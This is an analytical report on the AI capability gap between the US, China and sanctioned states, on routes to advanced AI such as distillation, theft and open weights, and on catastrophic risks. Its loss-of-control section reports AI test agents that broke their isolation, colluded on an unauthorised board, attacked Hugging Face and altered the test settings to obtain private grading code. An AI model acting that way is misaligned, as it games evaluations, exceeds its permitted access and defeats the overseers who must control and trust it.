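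American measures against distillation may have an effect sooner than the chip rule. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that they interfere with post-training, when developers refine a model, so they slow minor releases first. Limits on computing power do more harm to pretraining, the long first phase that a major new model needs. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and the chip rule could now push the release into 2027. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the overall gap could reach nine months if distillation becomes much harder. DeepSeek and Z.ai are working with Huawei on an alternative to Nvidia's chips, and the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

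### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A follower that stays four months behind falls further behind in capability if progress speeds up. Edwards and Emberson found that a four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress doubled from 2 points a month to 4, the same lag would correspond to 16 points.

Raschka's figures suggest that something like this happened in 2026. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days and 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days and 45 points behind. Ergo's lag in days was almost twice as long, but its gap in points was less than 50% larger, so progress seems to have sped up in the most recent months. However, the frontier moves in jumps, and one strong release could account for much of this. Mowshowitz had made the same point about Kimi K3 in the summer, saying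 that it was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now".

The most striking evidence of faster progress comes from OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

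This probably exaggerates how much overall progress has sped up, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect post-training. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on this measure, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training. OpenAI also tested its models on a fairly small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly due to the measurement.

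Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind credited this to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. DeepMind's index covers overall ability, so it is more relevant to the gap between countries than OpenAI's loss, but it may already be out of date.

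### Would AI that builds its successor lock in a lead?

Faster research does not by itself lengthen a lead measured in months. If a follower starts six months behind and takes as long over each advance as the leader did, it will stay six months behind however fast both go. The lag grows only if the follower takes longer over the same advances. If it took 20% longer to make the advances the leader made in two years, the lag would grow to almost 11 months. If copying let it make them in 20% less time, the lag would shrink to just over a month.

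A shortage of chips could well slow the follower. When AI does the research, the number of chips also limits how many AI researchers a developer can run at once. Anthropic cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its chip controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The leader could also keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one, which would give rivals less to distil.

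Post-training may also favour the leader. Qian cites an estimate that it used 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026. Post-training also needs specialised data, which Chinese developers still have to buy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with many paying users can train on those users' feedback. These companies can also use the revenue to pay for the next model.

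These advantages make the American lead more likely to grow than to shrink, provided the controls work and Chinese developers find it harder to copy. But the lead would not be permanent. DeepMind's figures suggest that people still do an essential part of the research, and a theft or a change of policy in Washington could give Chinese developers what they lack.

A longer lead might not make the United States willing to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the country would need before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better.

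### Europe, the Gulf states and Russia

The world outside the United States and China has received about 18% of the AI computing power that chipmakers have supplied since 2022, and some of that serves American and Chinese customers. Published estimates of the gap focus on these two powers, so other states' positions are easier to judge from what they own and can buy.

Location can be a misleading guide to a country's strength in AI. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the activities of a country's companies from the activities on its territory. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts only one. A government does not necessarily control either kind of activity. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company, so Britain could not count on using its models in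 a dispute with Washington.

Europe is strong in one essential part of the supply chain, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Europe also has its own developers, including Mistral in France. But the leading open-weight model on Raschka's index is Chinese, so any European open-weight model is at least three months behind the frontier and may be much further behind.

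The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, but they need American permission to buy advanced chips. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each. Washington could slow both programmes by refusing further licences. Lokshin's results suggest that cheap energy alone will not attract foreign customers, who care more about stable rules, reliable contracts and political alignment.

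Russia has less access to chips than any of these. The United States and its allies have banned sales of advanced chips to Russia since 2022, and Russia, unlike China, has no large AI chipmaker. Its biggest bank, Sberbank, and the technology company Yandex develop language models, but they rely on older stock and on chips obtained despite the sanctions. Russia is therefore probably further behind the United States than China is, though nobody has a reliable estimate of the gap in months. Iran and North Korea face similar bans and have much smaller economies. All three can still download Chinese open-weight models, so the models they build themselves are a poor guide to the AI they can use.

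## How could a state with few chips obtain advanced AI?

A state that cannot buy many advanced chips can still train its own small model, download an open-weight one, rent computing power, smuggle chips, train a model on a stronger model's answers, steal a model or ask an ally for help. These routes differ in how close they could bring the state to the frontier and how long it could stay there.

### Training a model at home

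A 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, counted 72 active projects in 37 countries that aimed to build AGI. The cost of competing at the frontier has since risen far beyond what most of these projects could pay. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model at several billion dollars and counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much.

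The final training run may be a fairly small part of developing advanced AI. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which cites Anthropic founder Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that some used considerably fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

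An Nvidia H100 chip can do about a thousand trillion operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in training. At this rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would keep about 29,000 H100s busy for 100 days. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* implies a rental price of roughly $17,000 a year for one H100, so the run would cost about $130 million.

The rest of the billions goes on experiments, failed runs, data, staff and the computers that serve customers. A rogue programme would not need to serve customers, but it would still need experiments to learn how to train such a model. It would also have to obtain 29,000 chips that nobody is supposed to sell it.

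### How falling costs help a follower

Better methods steadily reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of a sixfold reduction each year. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using results from 38 benchmarks. To estimate the effect of extra computation alone, they compared models within three of Meta's Llama families. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods with different amounts of computation. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods.

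Suppose the leader uses R times as much training compute as a follower, and the required computation falls by a factor of g each year. If the follower's own computing power stays the same, it reaches today's frontier after this many years:

ln(R) / ln(g)

If the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a state with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about 2.6 years to match today's frontier, and one with a thousandth would need about 3.9. If today's frontier model took 10^26 operations to train, a hundredth of that would take about 290 H100s running for 100 days.

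The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families range from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses three. The table shows how much the answer depends on this number.

| Annual fall in required computation | Years with a hundredth of the leader's compute | Years with a thousandth |
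|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| Threefold | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Sixfold | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Ninefold | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Fiftyfold | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The calculation's most important assumption is that new methods reach the follower immediately. If each one took a year to arrive, the 2.6 years would become 3.6. Leading developers now keep many of their methods secret, and McCandlish says Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, methods take time to spread even between neighbouring companies in California, and a sanctioned state would probably wait longer. The low figure for Claude therefore implies that a rogue programme would need fewer chips than outsiders had thought, but that knowledge would make up a larger share of what it lacked.

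Ho and colleagues also assume that methods improve equally fast for small and large training runs, which they did not have enough data to test. They left out distilled models, so a state that can distil another's model may do better than the table suggests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that newer hardware increases the computing power a dollar buys by a factor of 1.3 each year. A state with a hundredth of the leader's compute would then need 2.2 years instead of 2.6, if it could keep buying new chips.

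Meanwhile, the frontier has risen by 0.55 points a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If a programme's computing power never grew, better methods alone would improve it by about 0.3 points a year, little more than half the leaders' speed. When it reached today's frontier, it would need almost five more years to reach the level the leaders had reached by then.

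### Downloading a model and adapting it

A state that uses an open-weight model avoids nearly all of this work. The best ones are a few months behind the frontier, and a state can download them on the day of release. Running one takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and fits in the memory of one server with eight H100s.

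A state can then train the model further for its own purposes, and Anthropic's figures suggest how much this can improve it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on its capability index, Radar Digital reports. Anthropic had skilled staff and plenty of computing power for this work, so a weaker programme would probably gain less.

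North Korean hackers already run AI models on their own servers, where no developer can cut off access. 24tv.ua's *Хакеры из Северной Кореи автоматизировали свои атаки с помощью ИИ*, drawing on Reuters, reports that Kimsuky, a group under North Korea's military intelligence service, had set up software for running AI models locally and searching stolen documents with them. The security firm Genians found the software in the group's infrastructure.

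A state with few chips is limited more by how many copies of a model it can run than by access to models. One server can work on only a few long tasks at a time, whereas a leading developer can run huge numbers of AI agents at once. The state also depends on others to keep releasing models. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best ones, the state would keep those it had but would have to make the next advances itself.

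### Renting and smuggling computing power

Sanctions on North Korea mostly target physical goods, which leaves a gap for rented computers. Hyuk Kim warned in *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) that customers of commercial cloud services can use advanced chips and ready-made AI development tools without taking delivery of any hardware. Kim wrote the study for 38 North, a website about North Korea run by the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The study does not show that North Korea has rented advanced chips.

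Money might not stop a sanctioned state from renting chips for a large training run. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, more than eleven times the estimated rental cost of a 10^26-operation run. But large blocks of chips are scarce, and the biggest AI companies compete for them. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 newer chips, about twice the usual hourly price. A sanctioned state would have to place a very large order under a false identity and maintain it for months, and the owner could switch the machines off at any time. Renting is therefore better suited to adapting models than to training a frontier one.

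Smuggled chips are harder to take back. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Even 10,000 would be more than enough to run open-weight models, and several hundred thousand would support a frontier training run. But China can hide shipments in its enormous electronics trade, and it has engineers who can repair and connect the chips. Smaller, more isolated states have neither advantage, and gathering tens of thousands of chips of the same kind in one place would also be hard to hide.

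### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation works well for Chinese developers, but they also have large businesses and their own computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats distillation as one part of "drafting", a cycling term for riding in the leader's slipstream. A follower also learns which methods work before spending money on them, and can buy specialised training data a few months later for perhaps a tenth of the price. Waiting can therefore save a follower money even if it has no access to the strongest models.

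To make copying harder, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect users who are collecting answers to train other models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that copiers now obtain 90–99% less data, though it expects them to find ways round the safeguards. ChinaTalk also points to a grey market that resells access to the models. Hiding the reasoning does little to protect programming ability, because customers must see the code and the actions a model takes, and a copier can test whether the code works.

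A small state would struggle to match the scale of the largest copying campaigns. ChinaTalk reports that one by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges with Claude. Using a good open-weight model is easier, because the state can generate as many training examples as its chips allow without anyone watching. A model trained on those examples would usually have the same limits as the model that produced them, so distillation is mainly a way to make a smaller, cheaper model that is nearly as good.

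### Stealing a model's parameters

Theft is the only way a state with few chips could get straight to the frontier. The state could even steal a model that the developer had not released. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any national lead short-lived.

Developers take the risk of theft seriously enough to delay their work. Anthropic put off training its next model partly to protect the parameters better, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The post questions the company's motives and notes that outsiders cannot check the original schedule. But Anthropic had already told investors about the delay and the risk of theft in a document where a false statement could have legal consequences.

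North Korea has people who might attempt such a theft. Thousands of its IT workers hold remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, mostly to earn money for the state. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) reports that the state authorises some of them to steal intellectual property and that some seek jobs in AI development. Investigators watched one worker use a language model to answer questions in an interview with an AI-focused organisation. About 20 other companies offering AI work showed interest in the worker that day.

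This is evidence of attempts to get inside AI companies, but there is no public evidence that North Korea, Iran or Russia has stolen the parameters of a frontier model. A successful thief would, however, have good reason to keep the theft secret.

A stolen model also becomes outdated. If open-weight models stay six months behind the frontier, anyone can download something as good as the stolen model about six months after the theft. To stay at the frontier, the thief would have to keep stealing from companies that were improving their defences. A model that could make large advances in AI research by itself would be an exception, but its progress would still depend on how many experiments the thief's chips could run.

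### Help from an ally

An ally could supply chips, access to its data centres or an unpublished model. The agreement Russia and North Korea signed in June 2024 includes cooperation on AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* reports that Hong Min, an analyst at a South Korean research institute, sees signs of Russian help in the guidance and other features of North Korean drones. China could help much more than Russia, which has useful experience of drone warfare but is well behind the AI frontier and short of chips.

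An ally that helps a state build advanced AI could later withdraw that help. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb, but it withdrew the offer two years later as relations worsened, and soon recalled its advisers. China tested its own bomb in 1964, partly thanks to the earlier Soviet help. An AI programme that relied on an ally's data centres would be more vulnerable than China was, because the ally could cut off its access immediately.

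### What is known about North Korea

North Korea publishes little AI research. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) searched a database of scientific papers for about 800 technical terms and found 161 North Korean papers from 2017 to 2023, out of more than 2.5 million worldwide, which ranked the country 145th of 160. About 70 of its papers had Chinese co-authors, despite a 2016 United Nations ban on scientific cooperation. The count is rough because the database omits North Korea's own journals and the search terms include statistical methods that are not specific to AI.

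North Korean AI research offers some evidence of the state's intentions. In 2022, North Korean researchers described a program that learned a war game by trial and error, with rewards for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy and for surviving longer. Hyuk Kim infers that they had real artillery battles in mind. Another study from the same year used a method modelled on evolution to arrange fuel in a nuclear reactor more safely and efficiently. The researchers behind it work mainly on civilian nuclear power, and Kim found no record of foreign collaboration. Neither project required anything like a frontier model.

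Kim also points to a 2023 North Korean paper on transfer learning, a way to adapt an existing model using relatively little new data. In principle, North Korean researchers could teach a foreign model that recognises objects from the air to recognise military targets. The paper does not describe a weapon, so this is an inference from what the method allows.

The number of advanced chips in North Korea is unknown. Khang Vu, a political scientist at Boston College, argues in The Diplomat's *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026) that export controls have kept the country from getting enough for large-scale training, despite some smuggling. Vu also thinks it lacks the electricity for data centres, since it generated only 4.2% as much as South Korea in 2024. But that was still about 25 terawatt-hours, and a cluster of 29,000 H100s, drawing about 40 megawatts, would use 1.4% of that in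 a year. Total output alone therefore does not rule out a long training run, though an unreliable supply would be a serious problem for one.

Vu sees no shortage of talent, and North Korea's record in hacking partly supports this. But training a frontier model takes different skills, which few people outside the leading companies have practised. Some North Koreans working abroad may be learning them on the job. 38 North cites reports of new research units near the universities that train hackers, including Research Center 227, which is under military intelligence. It suggests that these units combine skills acquired abroad with work at home.

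North Korea's first known chatbot, "Fountain of Wisdom", appeared in November 2026. Morales (2026), in *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*, reports that it refuses to answer social and political questions. State media present it as a home-made model, but Mielnik (2026), in *To nie Claude, a Kim. Korea Północna ma własny ChatGPT*, thinks it probably adapts an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. That would fit the country's habit of reusing other people's software, but the broadcast that showed the chatbot did not reveal what it runs on.

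North Korea's claims about military AI need similar caution. In February 2026 Kim Jong Un said that a new rocket launcher used AI, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update February 25 2026* (2026). In May state media announced a test of an AI-guided cruise missile, according to The Independent's *North Korea ‘admits using artificial intelligence’ in new missile test* (2026). Outsiders have not confirmed what the AI does in either weapon. The analyst Bruce Bennett told Korea Daily that people and AI had quite possibly shared the flying in an earlier drone test. Vu expects North Korea to train its systems on Russian data from the war in Ukraine, but warns that a land war fought from trenches and across great distances is a poor guide to fighting around Seoul, which is 50 kilometres from the border.

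### Iran and Russia

Iran has a much larger research community than North Korea, and its universities publish thousands of AI papers a year, but many of its graduates emigrate. Part AI, an Iranian company, built its Persian-language model Dorna on Meta's open-weight Llama 3, which shows that Iranian developers can build on foreign models they download. In March 2025 the government unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform that officials said would work even if the country lost its connection to the global internet.

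Electricity is a more obvious constraint for Iran than for North Korea, because shortages in 2024 and 2025 repeatedly closed Iranian offices and schools. Iranian commanders say some of their missiles use AI, but outsiders cannot check this. There is better evidence that Iranian hackers use AI. In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian groups used its Gemini model more than any other state-backed hackers did, for tasks such as researching targets and writing deceptive messages. They were using an American company's service, so this reveals little about Iran's own models. Most of this evidence predates the American military operations in Iran in 2026.

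Russia has abundant electricity, strong mathematicians and established technology companies, but it has lost many of the people it would need. Its digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022. Sanctions have pushed its companies towards Chinese AI. T-Bank, a large bank, built its T-Pro model on Alibaba's Qwen. At the end of 2024, President Vladimir Putin ordered closer cooperation with China on AI.

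Russia also has the clearest record of military use. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Its computer contained a small Nvidia module of a kind sold for robots and cameras. Ukraine is at war with Russia, but it based the description on captured drones. Weapons like this need only a modest model and a cheap chip in each drone, so controls on the largest data-centre chips do little to prevent them.

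### The quickest route

A rogue programme can gain the most capability in the shortest time by downloading and adapting an open-weight model, because this is cheap, legal in many places and almost certain to work. Iranian and Russian developers have openly done so, and Kimsuky has the software to do the same. A government could get a stronger model by stealing one, but it cannot count on succeeding. Smuggling and renting chips matter mostly because they determine how many copies of a model the state can run and how far it can adapt them.

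On present evidence, a state with few chips could stay several months behind the leading developers as long as others publish strong models, and might briefly catch up by stealing one. To keep up after that, it would need far more chips and researchers than North Korea, Iran or Russia is known to have. If open releases and leaks of new methods both stopped, the gap would probably grow to years. If the leading developers paused while strong models remained available, the gap would shrink, but the state could not overtake them by copying alone.

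## Could a state that stays behind still cause a catastrophe?

A state whose AI stays behind could still cause a catastrophe, because many kinds of harm depend on what its AI can do rather than how it ranks. An AI that can shut down a city's unprotected water supply can still do so after a rival builds a stronger one. The leading powers' head start therefore protects people only if someone uses the time to build defences. In 2026, however, defenders were finding software flaws much faster than they fixed them.

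### Relative and fixed-level dangers

A relative danger depends on the gap between two states' AI capabilities. The main example is decisive advantage, since a state cannot impose its will on all others with AI that is worse than theirs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two degrees of this advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overcome nuclear deterrence as well. A state with a lagging programme cannot expect either over the leading powers, though it might still dominate a weaker neighbour.

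A fixed-level danger begins once an AI system reaches a certain ability, even if another system reached it earlier. For example, the system could escape its operators' control or help a team make a biological weapon. Armstrong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

Defenders can raise the level of capability needed to cause a catastrophe. For example, a hacking tool stops working once someone repairs the flaw it exploits. The table shows how a longer lead would affect each danger.

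| Danger from a lagging state | What it mainly depends on | Effect of a longer lead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage over the leaders | The gap between the two sides | Removes the danger |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | The attacker's AI and the state of the target's software | Gives more time for repairs |
| Biological weapons | AI, laboratories and trained people | Gives more time to prepare medical defences |
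| Loss of control | The AI's ability and its operators' care | Gives more time to develop safety methods, if the follower adopts them |
| A false alarm in automated nuclear command | The reliability of the warning system | Little, and pressure to automate may grow |
| War started out of desperation | Fear of falling further behind | May make war more likely |

### Lead time and defence time

Suppose the leader's AI reaches a dangerous level now and the follower's reaches it L months later. Defenders need D months to find the weaknesses, fix them and bring the fixes into use. If D is greater than L, people are exposed for

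D − L

months. With a lead of six months and defences that take ten, the exposure lasts four months. Doubling the lead would remove it, but so would cutting the defence time to six months.

The leader also has to tell the owners of vulnerable systems about the flaws it finds. An intelligence agency may prefer to keep a flaw for its own attacks, which is a reason to doubt that a state-controlled programme would use its lead well. The NSA reportedly used one Windows flaw for more than five years before telling Microsoft about it. Attackers then used the same flaw in the worldwide cyberattack of May 2017. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days earlier, but many computers still lacked it.

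A developer can lengthen the head start by giving a new model to defenders before anyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. It explained that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model's hacking skills. In October it widened access for vetted security teams. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the least restricted tier is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks.

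### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, a model of similar ability would have been available for anyone to download between August and November 2026. Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, so matching it may have taken longer.

Some of the defenders' progress is public. Anthropic publishes a record of the flaws its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. Each project has maintainers, often volunteers, who decide what to change. The table shows the findings at each stage from discovery to repair, using figures Anthropic (2026) gave on 2 November.

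| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms had confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers had answered | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws for which maintainers had released a fix | 629 |

Seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had released fixes for about one in eight of the reported flaws. Anthropic says human review is the main bottleneck, and it sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check.

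The security company VulnCheck gives a harsher account. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4%.

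Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to how each count defines a fix. VulnCheck counts fixes by the status Anthropic's ledger gives each flaw, while the figure of 629 includes every fix maintainers have released, even if they never replied to the report. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

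Even the larger figure implies a long wait. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026), records that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September. Maintainers had therefore released about 200 fixes in eight weeks. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 reports would take more than three years. But many of those reports were new, and maintainers may work faster once they have sorted through them.

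Many of the reports also describe little or no danger. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. He rejected 19 and rated six as low in severity, and the other nine still awaited a verdict.

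The ledger's 1,654 duplicates are worrying because, if defenders keep finding the same flaws as one another, an attacker with a similar model can probably find many of them too. VulnCheck points out that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. Some of the duplicates, though, may be repeats within Anthropic's own list.

Large companies seem to be doing better. CNA reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws for a single version of its Firefox browser, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. Large companies can pay people to write fixes and can often install them automatically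 on customers' machines.

Elsewhere, a fix protects a computer only once its owner installs it. In 2026 the median organisation took 43 days to do so, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* (2026), a summary of Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) notes that this was 11 days longer than the year before. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already used by attackers, down from 38%.

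A six-month lead may therefore be enough for a browser that updates itself, but too short for much open-source software. Some old equipment will never receive a fix, so no lead would be long enough to protect it unless its owners replaced it or disconnected it from the internet.

### How many flaws do attackers use?

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists about 109,000 publicly recorded security flaws for 2026 up to 5 December, more than double the roughly 48,000 for all of 2025. The monthly total rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November. In June, FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast 66,000 for the whole year, and the count passed that in September. AI accounts for much of the rise, though organisations have also been adding old flaws to the records.

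Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) reports 495 flaws for which the first evidence of real attacks appeared in the first half of the year. That is equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published in that time, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Flaws found with AI were no more likely to be used, as attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

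When the number of recorded flaws grows quickly, the number exploited also grows, even if the share exploited stays the same. VulnCheck had added 1,363 exploited flaws to its catalogue in 2026 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). If VulnCheck used the same counting method as in the first half of the year, the monthly number more than doubled after June.

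Attackers are also getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers had used 23% of exploited flaws by the day of publication.

These numbers are a better guide to crime than to war. Criminals use flaws to make money, so victims and researchers often notice. A state preparing for a conflict has reason to keep the best flaws it finds unused, so those would not appear among the 1.4%. It would also need only a few of them to do serious damage.

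Iran seems to have needed very little to do damage in France. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers took control of refrigeration at about 700 French shops and food businesses. The Los Angeles Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) reports that temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours. At least 15 fires broke out, and losses may have reached tens of millions of euros. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran did not comment on this case but routinely denies such attacks.

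Security experts thought the attack looked easy, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. The company behind many of the refrigeration units said several were obsolete or ran outdated software. Clubic reports that the maker of one type of controller involved had stopped issuing fixes in March. After VulnCheck published flaws in that controller type, someone tried to exploit one within 1 hour and 40 minutes, apparently without any link to Iran.

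The attack shows that a state far behind in AI can cause disruption in a leading economy. But spoiled food in 7% of a country's supermarkets falls far short of a catastrophe. A small team of hackers has limited time, so advanced AI could make a bigger difference by letting the same unit attack water, power, hospitals and food at once.

### Biological weapons

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training to make biological weapons. Safeguards like these do little against a state that runs an open-weight model on its own computers and can train it to stop refusing.

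AI would probably help a small group more than a state, because a state can already employ specialists. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff for nearly two decades after it signed the 1972 ban on such weapons. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. The sect lacked more than knowledge, though, and AI alone cannot supply a laboratory or practical skill.

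States also have a reason for restraint, since a contagious disease could spread to their own people. That risk would discourage a deliberate attack more than it would prevent an accident, and a ruler who expected to lose power anyway might care less about it.

Medical defences take longer to develop and distribute than a lead of a few months. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, which was exceptionally fast, but it took until about autumn 2021 for half of the world's population to get a first dose. Defenders cannot make a vaccine in advance for a disease they do not know about. The leading powers could make better use of their time by working on defences against many diseases, such as early detection, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, though putting these in place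 widely would take years.

### Loss of control in a careless programme

Even a leading developer can lose control of its systems for a time, as happened in July 2026 when AI agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Agents can carry out long tasks by themselves. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

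According to OpenAI, on 19 July five agents built on the others' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed the test's settings and retrieved private code for grading it. Amodei points out that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, and that some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He adds that the economic damage was minimal and that other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents.

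A programme seven months behind OpenAI could run equally capable agents by about February 2027, or somewhat later if OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. It might take less care with them than OpenAI. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warns that totalitarian regimes are bad at correcting their own mistakes, so they might lose control of a powerful system. Hendrycks and colleagues add that if one state loses control of its AI, every other state is in danger.

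There are good reasons to hope that stronger AI elsewhere could contain a weaker system. The leading powers would have far more computing power, would have studied models of similar ability for months, and could use better models to search for an escaped one. A large model could not run on most home computers, and the owners of data centres could look for unauthorised copies. An accident at the frontier would be more dangerous because there would be no stronger AI to contain the system that escaped.

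But a weak program can be very hard to remove from the internet. Conficker, a worm that used no AI, appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of computers, even though Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used a month earlier. Companies and researchers worked together to block the internet addresses through which it could receive instructions, and its makers never used the infected computers for a major attack. Three years later, Microsoft was still finding it on more than a million machines. An AI system could also plan and look for new flaws, which Conficker could not do.

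National borders would make containment harder. If the system kept running in the rogue state's data centre, outsiders could not switch it off without that government's help. The government might not know that anything had gone wrong, or might deny it. Defenders would also have to quickly give their own AI broad access to the world's networks, which would be dangerous if that AI had faults like those of OpenAI's agents.

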